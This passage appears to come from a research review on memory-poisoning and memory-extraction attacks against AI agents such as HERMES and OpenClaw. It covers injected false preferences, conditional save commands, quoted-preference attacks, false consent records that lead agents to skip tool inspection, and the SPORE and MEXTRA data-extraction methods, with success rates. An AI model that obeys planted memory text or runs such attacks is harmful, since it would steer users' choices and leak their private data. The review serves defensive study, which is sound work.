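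Vague retention rules in the prompt also make false entries more likely. The version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined told the model to save relevant or important information. A traveller's choice of booking firm is relevant to a travel assistant, so the false sentence satisfies the rule as well as a true one would. The rule places no condition on the source of an entry. Compaction prompts have the same gap, because they instruct the model to keep what is important without requiring it to distinguish the user's words from a stranger's.

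The central weakness in the surrounding software is that it stores whatever the model decides to save without checking it first. The software also puts text from every source into one context, so an email can affect that decision. An attacker can even influence when compaction happens, since a long document may fill the context while the hostile text is still in it.

The remaining two weaknesses are that the agent saves skills without inspecting their content, and that its later attempts to improve them can reinforce a planted step. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents derived new skills from old ones. Removing only the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all.

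The count of nine is approximate, because Dash and colleagues call the missing check on skills structurally equivalent to the missing check on other entries, and the self-improvement weakness applies only to HERMES. The claim that entries go unchecked also needs qualifying for current versions of both agents. Nous Research states that HERMES scans entries for signs of prompt injection and credential theft, and blocks those that contain invisible characters. But a scan for suspicious patterns is unlikely to stop a sentence about a preferred travel agency.

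OpenClaw's background process, which moves material from daily notes into long-term memory, excludes content from untrusted sources. This exclusion doesn't cover the daily notes, which the agent can search. Notes from the current and previous day also load automatically at the start of some new sessions. The safeguard also depends on correct labels. If the agent copied a claim from an email into its notes and the software then labeled the note as the agent's own, the claim could enter long-term memory.

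### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker supplies and which channel carries it into memory. They also distinguish *strong-signal* attacks, whose text contains a pattern a detector could recognise, from *weak-signal* attacks, whose text looks like legitimate content.

| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | Write channel | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An instruction to save something | Explicit instruction | Strong |
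| Conditional command insertion | An instruction to save something once the user gives an ordinary reply, such as "yes" | Explicit instruction | Strong |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One claim repeated in the same or different words, so that it seems important | Compaction | Strong |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement that seems worth keeping | Standing policy | Weak |
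| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a task that went well | Standing policy | Weak |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task that includes a hostile step and ends successfully | Task turned into procedure | Weak |

Corvane Travel could mount a strong-signal attack on the traveller by sending her a fare offer with a line instructing her assistant to record the firm as her preferred agency. When she asks for a summary of her inbox, the model wrongly treats the line as an instruction to follow and saves the entry. A detector can look for such lines because ordinary fare offers rarely contain instructions about what the reader's software should remember.

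The conditional version of this attack would be harder to reconstruct afterwards. The attacker uses the email to tell the assistant to save the preference when the traveller next agrees to something. When the assistant asks whether to add the date to her calendar and she says yes, the false entry appears immediately after her genuine message, as though she had consented to it.

For a weak-signal attack, the firm could send a document that looks like a record of her last trip, in which the assistant needed a flight to Zurich, booked it through Corvane Travel, and had no problems. The document contains no request, but an agent that learns from past tasks may store the record and book the next trip the same way. Every sentence could appear in a genuine record, so a detector would need other evidence, such as a list of the assistant's actual bookings.

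The line between strong and weak signals is less clear than it appears in the table. Dash and colleagues list statements about what "the user requires" among the patterns that mark explicit commands, yet one of their examples of weak-signal fact injection uses the same form. They class repetition as a strong signal, but their example of it consists of plain statements, and their instructions for generating test cases include a weak-signal version. Signal strength therefore seems to depend on each text's wording rather than its class, so a detector's results for a class will depend partly on how the researchers phrased their examples.

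### Attackers with more access

The attackers whom Dash and colleagues exclude need more access, but they may not have to deceive the model at all.

Some agents, including HERMES and OpenClaw, keep their memory in text files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code, with instruction files that users write and notes that Claude adds. Someone at the traveller's unlocked laptop could type the sentence about Corvane Travel into such a file, and a malicious program could do the same, as the MemoryTrap demonstration against Claude Code showed. A better retention rule would not help, because the model would not be deciding what to store.

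Nous Research's *Security* lists restrictions on writing files as one of eight layers of protection for HERMES. These restrictions apply only to the agent's own file tools, so another program running under the same user account could write to the files without them. A false entry in the memory files of HERMES, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can also spread to OpenClaw, which can import those files.

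A thief who takes over the traveller's account can simply tell the assistant to remember Corvane Travel. HERMES restricts who may talk to it, but someone using her account on a messaging service could appear to be her. Recording the source of each entry would not expose the thief either. Lin and colleagues propose that every entry m should have an identified source and that this source should have permission to write it at time t:

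src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(m), m, t) = 1

The symbol ⊥ stands for a missing source, and auth returns 1 if the source is authentic and has permission. An entry written from the stolen account could meet both conditions and list the traveller as its source.

When several users share a memory store, an attacker may need only ordinary access to the agent to plant a false entry. Lin and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker asks questions phrased so that the agent itself writes the malicious record. If the traveller's company has one travel assistant for all its employees, a colleague could affect her bookings this way. People and software can also contaminate a shared store by accident. Nous Research warns against running two HERMES agents from the same directory, because each would build on the other's entries, producing a memory that nobody wrote.

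The operator, the company that runs the assistant, has the widest access. It could insert the sentence about Corvane Travel into thousands of profiles, or change the retention policy so that the assistant saves favourable mentions of firms that pay for this. A dishonest employee with enough access could do the same on a smaller scale. Provenance offers little protection if the operator keeps the provenance records. He and Yu's guarantees, for example, hold only if nobody has tampered with the accepted record, the signing keys or the component that checks the agent's statements, and an operator might control all three.

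Users may also falsify their own profiles to obtain treatment meant for other people.

### Possible routes and actual success

By analyzing an agent's design, researchers can find routes into its memory and the conditions an attack must meet, though they may miss some routes. They cannot tell from the design alone how often an attack will work, because that depends on the model, the wording and the agent's settings. When Dash and colleagues ran their benchmark, MPBench, on HERMES and OpenClaw, they found that the same class of attack could succeed often against one agent and rarely against the other.

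Lin and colleagues follow a memory entry through six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, use in an action, sharing, and deletion or restoration. In each phase they consider integrity, confidentiality, availability and *governance*, by which they mean accountable control over what enters memory, who can use it and how it can be removed. Dash and colleagues explain the writing phase in more detail, particularly the difference between what triggers a write and what determines its content.

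The wider view includes attacks that the six classes miss. Dash and colleagues define success as the presence of a false statement in memory, so getting the traveller's vegetarian entry deleted would not count. Yet the memory tool in HERMES can remove entries as well as add them, and Lin and colleagues note that Mem0 lets a language model choose whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. Some systems store memory as a *graph*, a network of people and things joined by relationships. In an attack called ShadowMerge, ordinary-looking conversations introduce conflicting relationships, which the software attaches to the same person or thing when it merges new information with old.

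Memory can mislead even when every entry is true. Lin and colleagues report experiments in which an agent's later behaviour depended on which experiences it kept and the order in which it combined them. If the traveller's assistant kept only the bookings she had made in a hurry, it might conclude that she doesn't care about price. An attacker who could influence which entries were kept would not have to invent anything, and checking whether each entry is true would find no errors.

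The survey groups writing attacks by the access they require, from adding documents to a collection down to influencing a web page that the agent visits. Lin and colleagues warn that the success rates they list are not directly comparable, because each study used its own procedure and its own base for the percentage. They screened more than 200 works for the original review and kept about 90, but did not archive their exact search terms or individual decisions, so nobody can fully repeat the selection. Seven of the eight authors are affiliated with MemTensor, a company that develops memory software, and they disclose that several of the systems they discuss have authors in common with the survey. This is more reason for caution about the remedies they favour than about the attacks they collect, most of which come from other research groups.

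## Laboratory experiments on planting false memories

Early experiments on agents' memories gave the attacker more access than an outside firm like Corvane Travel would have. According to Han's *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), AgentPoison (2024) showed that a few malicious entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base can control what the agent retrieves. The attacker needed direct access to the store, and anyone with that access could simply type the false sentence into the traveller's profile. MINJA (2025) removed this requirement by using questions to make the agent write the malicious records itself, disguised as its normal reasoning. But the attacker still has to converse with the agent, and can affect the traveller only if the agent uses the same memory for both of them.

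Most of the 2026 experiments drop both assumptions. The attacker can only place text in something the assistant will read, which is closer to Corvane Travel's position. Success rates in these experiments range from nearly zero to nearly 100%, mainly because the experiments measure different stages of the attack on different systems.

### A reusable attack tested on six models

Pulipaka and colleagues used two language models to find their reusable wording. One proposed a template, which the researchers' software tried on a batch of documents. The other examined the failures, such as when the assistant had treated the text as untrusted, and suggested changes. The researchers then kept the template that worked best on assistants not used in the search. An attacker who copied this method would need similar assistants to practise on and a way to check what those assistants had saved, but would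 not need access to the internal workings of the victim's assistant.

An optional step rewords the false memory so that similarity search is more likely to find it. The attacker guesses n questions, q₁ to qₙ, that the victim might ask later. Among rewordings m̃ that keep the original meaning, the attacker chooses the one with the highest average similarity:

(1/n) × [sim(m̃, q₁) + … + sim(m̃, qₙ)]

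Corvane Travel could guess that its target will ask about flights and fares. It would then choose an entry that mentions booking flights rather than one that only names the firm.

The main test used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources and included news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change how the assistant talked to the user, for example by making it favour a brand (a "behaviour goal" in the table). In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent did with its tools, such as where it uploaded files (an "action goal"). Pulipaka and colleagues tested both common designs for writing memory, the memory tool and the separate manager. All figures in the table are percentages.

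| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write rate, behaviour goals, memory tool | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Write rate, behaviour goals, separate manager | 80.4 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 54.2 | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| Write rate, action goals, memory tool | 97.0 | 91.5 | 6.5 | 67.0 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
| Write rate, action goals, separate manager | 61.5 | 46.5 | 5.5 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |

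The optimised template had a write rate of 99.8% on GPT-5.5 for behaviour goals, compared with 4.2% for an older attack that hid the false memory in an invented user review. A low write rate in a test may therefore mean only that nobody has yet searched for better wording.

The separate manager lowered the write rate because it received only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the document. The attack therefore had to make the assistant repeat the false claim and then get the manager to save it. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five managers, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, in 63.8%. The main test also used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the rates in the table's manager rows would probably be lower with a more cautious manager.

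Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to attack, especially when the memory would have changed an agent's actions. Of the behaviour-goal cases in which it saved nothing, it openly refused in 41.9%, while no other model did so in more than 4.1%. The others usually answered the user's question without mentioning the hostile text. A user who sees an open refusal learns that the document is hostile and can stop using it or warn whoever sent it.

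These rates also depend on the software around the model. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed the companies' system prompts, mostly from leaked copies, and imitated how each product presents documents and memories. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in a setup modelled on Claude or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted action goals fairly well in more permissive setups, which suggests that its training accounts for part of the difference.

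### Whether the planted entry is retrieved and used

Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieval and use separately because Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted too few of the action goals to measure these later stages reliably from those cases alone. For these tests, they placed a standard set of false memories in the store themselves. To get realistic wording, they asked each model directly to save the false memory and used its paraphrase, or another model's if it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 56.5% of the action goals even when asked directly.

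The later sessions consisted of 200 conversations of three to six turns and 200 tasks in a simulated OpenClaw workspace. Half of each group concerned the same subject as the planted memory. For the traveller, a request for a flight to Oslo would be related to the entry about Corvane Travel, while a request to proofread a letter would not.

When a language model chose which memory entries to load, it loaded the planted one in 90 to 98% of related sessions. In unrelated sessions, it loaded the planted entry in 3 to 8% of conversations and 13 to 18% of agent tasks. Similarity search was much less selective for memories about an agent's actions. Even when it could return only five entries from a store of 40 to 60, it returned the planted one in 98 or 99% of unrelated tasks. A planted instruction about file handling resembles almost any request an agent receives, so an agent that relies on similarity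 search may load it every time.

The use rate followed the same pattern. With the planted entry in context, models carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 60 to 89% of related tasks and 6 to 17% of unrelated ones. In conversations, the entry influenced the answers in 42 to 85% of related cases and at most 6% of unrelated ones. The paper's abstract also gives the 60 to 89% range, which applies only when the system has already stored and retrieved the false memory. The paper's introduction mislabels this range as a retrieval rate.

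Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the gap to how useful the entry seems. When the traveller asks for a flight, a note about her usual booking firm looks like information a good assistant should consider, and the assistant can follow it while still doing what she asked. The note is not obviously relevant when she wants a letter proofread. Brand preferences had the highest average use rate of the five kinds of false memory tested in conversations, at 41.5% across related and unrelated requests.

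A conversation counted as using the planted entry even if the entry influenced the answer only slightly. The entry materially changed the answer in 63 to 84% of the conversations it influenced, depending on the model.

Instructions to send data to an outside address were hard to plant but effective once stored. Of the five kinds of action goal, they had the lowest or second-lowest write rate for every model that used a memory tool, but once they were in memory, every model followed them more often than any other kind. A model may treat an upload address as dangerous when the request to remember it comes from a document, but as part of the user's normal routine when the address comes from its own memory. Safety training that focuses on what models write to memory would leave them prone to following such instructions once stored.

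### One end-to-end calculation

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and action goals show what the separate rates amount to together. For related requests, the write rate is 6.5%, the retrieval rate 94% and the use rate 60%:

0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037, or 3.7%

For unrelated requests, the retrieval rate is 14% and the use rate is 6%, which gives about 0.05%. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on how often she asks about the subject the attacker chose.

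An appendix to the paper reports a coupled test, which follows the same cases through all three stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory in three of 100 related cases. The system retrieved all three entries and the model acted on each, so the end-to-end rate was 3.0%.

The two results are close partly by coincidence. In the coupled test, the write rate was less than half as high, but the retrieval and use rates were both 100%. Three successes in 100 cases give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the difference between 3.0% and 3.7% could easily be due to chance.

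The two methods can also disagree because the product equals the end-to-end rate only if the use rate is based on memories that the model itself stored and the system then retrieved. The 60% use rate comes from the standard set, which includes memories that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to save. A false memory that looks harmless enough to store may also look harmless enough to follow, in which case the true use rate would be above 60%. Three cases are too few to test this.

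The lower write rate is harder to explain. GPT-5.4's rate also fell, from 97.0% in the main test to about 80% in the coupled test. The coupled test used a single fixed attack, so its wording may have differed from the main test's, or the models may have responded differently in another run.

The end-to-end rates for the other models in the coupled test were far higher, at 60 to 66% for action goals with related requests, but they fell to between 2 and 5% when the request was unrelated. For behaviour goals with related requests, the rates ranged from 41.0 to 73.9%, including 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model's resistance to dangerous instructions did not extend to false preferences such as the one about Corvane Travel.

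Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand in the live web interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude, where it planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They used only attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results are evidence that the laboratory setup resembled the products. They do not show that 96% of all attacks on either product would succeed.

### The same model in two agents

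Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases, and used it to compare two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. The write rate, averaged over the attack classes, was 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES.

The agents differed even more in how often stored false memories affected their later behaviour. Each test continued with a new session in which the user asked about a related subject. In that session, 17.40% of the false memories that OpenClaw had stored affected its behaviour, compared with 64.70% for HERMES. These percentages cover both retrieval and use, which Dash and colleagues did not measure separately. Multiplying the storage rate by the rate of later effect within each attack class, then averaging the classes, gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

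Dash and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to two design choices. HERMES stores information more readily, and it places a copy of its memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, so the false entry is always in the model's context. In the configuration they describe, OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve a stored entry, and sometimes it does not. Automatic loading would save the traveller from repeating that she is a vegetarian, but it would also give the model the sentence about Corvane Travel in every session.

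The write rate alone can give a misleading picture of which attacks matter. On OpenClaw, delayed commands, which wait for the user to say something like "yes", entered memory in 67.89% of tests, compared with 18.25% for ordinary commands. But only 13.79% of the entries created by delayed commands affected later behaviour, compared with 44.23% for ordinary commands, so their overall success rates were similar, at about 9% and 8%. On HERMES, repeating a claim until the agent's summary included it had the highest write rate, 85.17%, but the delayed command had a higher overall success rate, at about 70%.

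### How a false memory spreads over many tasks

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested whether a false memory fades or spreads as an agent continues to work, which a single later session cannot show. They used 155 *trajectories*, sequences of 3 to 60 tasks that an agent completes in order while its memory accumulates. They appended the hostile text once, usually to a tool result in the first task, and did not intervene again. The attack aimed to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in the travel tasks and transfer $10 to the attacker's account in the banking tasks.

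The researchers ran the trajectories with five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes on past sessions. Graphiti records people, things and the relationships between them. Letta keeps a core memory that is always in the model's context, and older material that the model searches. Mem0 extracts short facts, and Memora links such facts to the sessions they came from. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model.

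The researchers also optimised the attack for each memory system. They gave a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a description of how the system stored and retrieved information. The model then revised the hostile text over several rounds of practice on a separate set of simulated tasks. The attacker never accesses the victim's memory directly but must know which memory software the victim uses.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack affected at least one later task.

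| Memory system | One area of work, original attack | One area of work, optimised attack | Mixed work, no earlier conversations | Mixed work, about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.70 | 70.97 | 46.77 | 31.45 |
| Graphiti | 24.73 | 30.11 | 25.00 | 12.90 |
| Letta | 16.67 | 50.54 | 37.90 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 14.52 | 39.78 | 32.26 | 21.77 |
| Memora | 38.71 | 66.67 | 60.48 | 45.16 |

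The last two columns are comparable because both cover agents that switch between office work, travel, banking and messaging. In the last column, harmless earlier conversations filled the memory before the attack. They reduced the attack's reach in every system because the false entry had to compete with more material for retrieval. For most people who have used an assistant for months, its memory is probably closer to this condition than to being empty.

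Letta's results changed the most. Without earlier conversations, the hostile content reached the model in 55.66% of later tasks. With them, it did so in only 7.94%, and the model never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised new information. The model sees the core memory in every task, so an attack that isn't stored there may have no effect.

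The share of affected runs is a poor measure of how often the attacker gets what they want. In Memora with earlier conversations, the attack affected 45.16% of runs but only 5.32% of the later tasks in them. For the traveller, this would mean that most of her bookings were normal and an occasional one went to Corvane Travel, which she might never notice. A firm that earns a commission would be satisfied with that. For an attacker who wants a single bank transfer, the share of runs is the better measure, because one affected task is enough.

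Optimisation helped the attack at different stages in different systems. It raised the rate at which Mem0 stored the hostile text from 60.75% to 77.42%. In Letta, the effect came mainly after retrieval. Among later tasks in which the agent saw the hostile text, the share in which it acted on the text rose from 23.59% to 64.06%. Graphiti stored some form of the text in nearly every run but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks, because it returns short statements about relationships instead of the original session. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word, but none of the facts it returned contained the text.

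Memora has the opposite problem, because retrieving a harmless fact can also retrieve hostile text. After finding relevant facts, the system can load the full sessions they came from. If the traveller's assistant learned her seat preference in the same session it read Corvane Travel's text, a search for the preference might return both.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways hostile content can remain in memory. *Persistence* means the system retrieves an entry written during the original attack. *Propagation* means it retrieves an entry created or rewritten later that also contains the hostile content. Suppose the assistant reads the false preference, books a flight with Corvane Travel and stores a note about the booking. The next time she travels, it may retrieve both the preference and the note. The note makes the preference look well established, and it remains in memory even if the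 preference is deleted.

MemoryDojo removes retrieved memories from the record of each task before the memory system processes it, so the software does not simply copy old entries into new ones. A hostile entry can therefore propagate only through something the agent wrote or did. Even so, with the original attack, 18 to 40% of the tasks that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one propagated entry, depending on the memory system. With the optimised attack, the range was 37 to 63%. Tasks that retrieved a propagated entry usually retrieved the original too. Yang and colleagues suggest that retrieving both makes the instruction more credible to the model, but they did not test this by removing one of the two.

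The attack could also harm memories it did not target. After trajectories with earlier conversations, the researchers asked a question about them. Agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 answered less accurately when they had encountered the hostile text.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from using the same abbreviation for different measures. MPBench uses "ASR" (attack success rate) for the write rate, while MemoryDojo uses it for the share of runs in which the agent obeys the hostile text immediately, before memory is involved. "RSR" also has two meanings, only one of which is a retrieval rate.

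| What the study measures | Pulipaka and colleagues | Dash and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile content enters memory | IR | ASR | ISR |
| Hostile content returns to the context | RR, as a share of stored entries | No separate measure | RSR, as a share of all later tasks |
| Stored content changes later behaviour | AUR, counting only cases with the entry in context | RSR, as a share of stored entries | BRT, as a share of all later tasks; BR, as a share of runs |
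| The agent obeys at once, in the session with the attack | No measure | No measure | ASR |

The two RSRs measure different outcomes and have different denominators. Dash and colleagues' RSR of 64.70% for HERMES is the share of stored entries that changed the agent's behaviour in the next session. Yang and colleagues' RSR of 64.88% for Letta is the share of later tasks in which hostile content was in the context, whether or not the agent acted on it. The agent acted on it in only 15.30% of all later tasks.

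The studies also differ in what they count as a successful write. Pulipaka and colleagues and Dash and colleagues require the entry to keep the attacker's meaning. Yang and colleagues also count fragments, which helps explain why four of their five memory systems have write rates close to 100% even with the original attack. All three studies rely on language models to judge most results.

Real differences remain after allowing for these. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the subject of the later request has a large effect. In MPBench, the later request is always a related question, which favours the attacker, whereas a MemoryDojo trajectory contains whatever tasks come next. In the mixed trajectories, a memory about one area of work affected tasks in another area in four of the five systems, but much less often than it affected tasks in the same area.

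Two studies that use the same software may not test the same thing. Dash and colleagues describe OpenClaw as loading stored memories only when it searches for them, while Pulipaka and colleagues class it among the systems that load every memory. The configuration or version may explain the difference, and how memories are loaded directly affects the retrieval rate. Pulipaka and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also both test memory based on Mem0, but the memory manager receives only the question and the answer in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, while the record of each task in Yang and colleagues' experiment also includes the tool results, which contain the hostile text.

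The model also affects how well these attacks work, but which models are most vulnerable depends on the memory system. When Yang and colleagues gave identical attacks to four models, the share of affected runs with Memora ranged from 43.01% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 84.95% for GPT-5.4 mini. With Graphiti, however, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected model, at 2.15%. A company therefore has to test its model and memory system together to learn how safe its assistant is, because it can't work this out by combining separate studies' results for each.

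### When an assistant adopts someone else's preference

In the experiments described so far, the attacker tells the assistant something false or gives it an instruction it should ignore. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) created a false memory without doing either. Their attack uses social platforms for AI agents, such as Moltbook, where agents post about their experiences and learn from one another.

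The attacker's agent publishes a post quoting a conversation in which its own user says he prefers a certain tool. The post states who published it and whose conversation it is. When the victim's agent reads the post, its memory system extracts the preference and keeps the label "user" but loses the surrounding explanation. In the victim's memory, "user" means the victim. If the traveller's assistant read such a post by an agent whose owner books through Corvane Travel, it might record that "the user prefers to book through Corvane Travel", and it would have no reason to doubt the entry later.

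Bu and colleagues describe this with a function ρ that assigns each label to a person. For the traveller's assistant a, the normal rule is

ρₐ(user) = the traveller

The correct value inside the quotation is the other agent's owner. The attack works when the memory system applies the normal rule to quoted text.

The experiments covered five memory systems and six models, using 500 requests for which an agent had to choose a tool. The candidate tools were designed to be equally attractive without the attack. The attack steered the agent to the attacker's tool with an average success rate of 92.37%. An extended version also planted another preference, such as a wish for more accurate results. The attacker's tool then included an optional field for sensitive information, with a claim that filling it in would improve accuracy. This version obtained the information with an average success rate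 of 69.57%.

These experiments assume that the victim's agent reads the post and learns from it, so the attack would not reach an agent that never visits such a platform. The attack also was not always the most effective way to influence the choice of tool. With the memory system Hindsight, an older technique that manipulates tool names and descriptions steered the two GPT-5.6 models in 84% and 90% of cases, compared with 68% and 75% for the quoted conversation. However, the quoted conversation obtained sensitive information from the two models in 50% and 57% of cases, while the older technique obtained none.

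The experiment shows that provenance alone cannot establish whether an entry is trustworthy. A record saying that the preference came from another agent's post would be correct, and so would the post itself, but the memory would still be wrong about whose preference it is. A memory system needs to store whose preference it is separately and keep that information when it shortens the text.

### When memory serves as permission

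Besides changing an assistant's recommendations through false preferences, an attacker can remove the check before it acts by planting a false record of consent. Han tested this with a malicious tool that was presented as reporting a computer's status but ran the attacker's commands and sent them the results. The tool used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI systems. A false memory recorded that the user had already approved the tool and that the agent should call it in future without reviewing it.

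The user then made an ordinary request that gave the agent a reason to use the tool. Han repeated the test under five conditions with three agents and three underlying models, for 900 trials in total. The main measure was the breach rate, the share of trials in which the model did not refuse. This rate is higher than the rate of successful theft because it includes attacks that the surrounding software stopped after the model had complied.

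Without a warning, the breach rate was 90.6%. It fell to 9.4% when Han added a label requiring the agent to inspect the tool's code and to refuse to use the tool if it could not do so. With both the label and the false memory, the rate rose to 61.7%. The memory gave the agent a reason to skip the inspection, and the agent often accepted that reason over an explicit rule, even though the memory provided no new technical ability or evidence about the tool's code.

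GLM could follow the warning despite the false memory, but DeepSeek and MiniMax usually followed the memory instead. Stronger wording about the user's consent generally made the warning even less effective, though not consistently for MiniMax. In a smaller test with another malicious tool, the warning alone prevented every attack, but 60.0% of attacks succeeded once Han added the false memory.

Han planted both the tool and the memory in advance, so the experiment tests what happens once they are in place, not how often an outsider could get them there. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planting memories that change an agent's actions is easy with some models but rarely works with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacker may not always be necessary. Han cites EAL-Bench, a benchmark for cases in which an agent's own memory misrepresents what the user has authorised. For example, the traveller might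 allow her assistant to pay for one flight to Zurich, and the assistant might record that it may pay for all her flights. If it also holds the false entry about Corvane Travel, it could book with the firm and pay without asking her, so she would have no chance to notice the unfamiliar name before the money left her account.

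## Laboratory experiments on extracting and leaking stored user data

Someone can learn about the traveller's illness from the true entries in her assistant's memory, without planting anything there. These entries can leak when a stranger questions the assistant, when the assistant calls a hostile tool, when several users share one memory, or when an observer draws conclusions from personalised recommendations. Assistants also disclose stored facts without any attacker, because they wrongly treat them as necessary for a task.

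### What a compiled profile reveals

Suppose the traveller's assistant follows a rule against saving health information, so it never stores the entry about the clinic. Over several months it saves three other notes (the address is invented):

1. She flies to Zurich on the first Monday of every month.
2. In Zurich she stays within walking distance of 9 Halden Street.
3. 9 Halden Street is the address of a private cancer clinic.

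The last note comes from a city guide that the assistant read while looking for hotels. No single note contains information about her health, but together they suggest that she has cancer treatment once a month. Without the street address in the second note, the memory would still contain her travel dates and the clinic, but nothing would link the clinic to her. A filter that inspects each note as the assistant writes it can't prevent this, since the note that makes the inference possible may come last.

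Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, measured how often assistants state such conclusions unasked. Each of the 288 synthetic cases in their benchmark, MemJoin, spreads a sensitive fact over several sessions so that no single session reveals it. The assistant then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the fact, such as writing a message to change a payment date. The answering model, Qwen3.5-9B, received at most five items from memory and an instruction not to volunteer unnecessary private facts.

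The model stated the complete fact in at least two of three attempts in 5.9 to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used. The rate was 22.9% when the model received every session word for word, and zero when it received no history. LangMem had the lowest rate, largely because it supplied all the necessary details in only 60.2% of trials. When it did supply them, the model disclosed the fact about as often as with the other systems. The model was small and reliably completed the task in no more than about a fifth of cases, so a stronger assistant could leak more or less.

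### Questioning the system directly

The simplest way to extract memories is to ask for them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, MEXTRA. In each message, the attacker tells the agent to output the earlier requests it has retrieved, in a form that fits its normal work, such as typing them into a shop's search box. The attacker has no access to the agent beyond sending it messages.

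The researchers tested two agents running on GPT-4o, each with 200 earlier requests in memory. With 30 messages, they extracted 50 of these requests from EHRAgent, which answers clinicians' questions about patient records, and 26 from RAP, which shops online. When they left out the instruction specifying the output format, the numbers fell to 36 for EHRAgent and 6 for RAP.

Each message can expose only the records the system retrieves for it, three or four in these agents, so an attacker has to vary the messages to extract more. The number extracted also depends on the search method. EHRAgent normally ranks records by edit distance, which compares spelling. When the researchers switched it to similarity of meaning, the same number of messages yielded 20 requests instead of 50. An attacker who works out the search method can adapt the messages to it. In a test on RAP with 50 messages, adding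 varied shopping topics raised the number of records retrieved from 35 to 84, although the agent did not output all of them.

These results depend on all users of an agent sharing one store, which many products avoid. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separating users would limit the attack. As with MINJA, a colleague could try this on the traveller only if the agent used one memory for both of them. If a service separates its users, a stranger with an account there would retrieve only his own records.

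### Hostile tools

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, found a way around that separation. Their attacker publishes a useful tool, such as a weather service, and waits for someone's agent to call it. The attacker can change the tool's replies at any time and can practise on an ordinary account, but cannot see the victim's memory, the model or its prompts.

The attack, called SPORE, exploits agents that search their memory automatically after every tool reply. If the traveller asks about the weather in Zurich, it proceeds as follows:

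1. The tool's first reply instructs the agent to call it again and include the conversation so far. This instruction remains in the conversation.
2. Each later reply contains only a topic, such as health. The memory system uses the topic as a search query, and the agent passes the entries it finds to the tool in its next call.
3. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, the tool leaves an instruction that can restart the process later.

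Earlier methods put the instruction and the topic in the same text. Because the instruction was always the same, it pulled every search towards the same entries. Once SPORE has separated the two, it can choose topics a₁ to aₙ so that the searches overlap as little as possible. If R(a) is the set of entries the system retrieves for topic a, the attacker wants to maximise the number of different entries:

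|R(a₁) ∪ R(a₂) ∪ … ∪ R(aₙ)|

The attacker cannot compute this in advance, so the software picks topics that lie far from the entries it has already received.

Gao and colleagues filled each victim's memory with 200 records from a collection of medical conversations. In a test with GPT-5-mini, SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records over 200 requests that called the tool. The best older method extracted 30.0%, and MEXTRA, adapted for use by a tool, extracted 3.0%. SPORE extracted 75.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% with a DeepSeek model. In the GPT-5-mini test, the user still received a correct answer to 61.5% of requests, whereas the older methods always ended in an error that might have made the user suspicious.

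Most tools don't get 200 calls from one person. SPORE extracted 47.0% when the user called the tool 20 times and discussed other things in between. It extracted 76.5% when she called the tool only once and then asked 200 routine questions in new sessions, because the restart instruction had been saved in her long-term memory. The 76.5% rate depends on her often asking about the subject the attacker attached to the instruction, such as her recent plans. When her questions were less similar to that subject, the rate was 42.0%.

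The researchers also ran the attack on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, using isolated agents and test data. The attack extracted 29.5% to 67.5% of the records, depending on the platform and on how often the user called the tool.

### Why separate storage is not enough

A system that separates its users lets a session read an entry m only if

owner(m) = u

where u is the user of that session. A stranger's session fails this test. In SPORE, the traveller's own assistant reads her own entries in her own session, so the test is passed and the data leaves in the parameters of a tool call. Stopping it requires another test, which depends on the recipient r and the task t:

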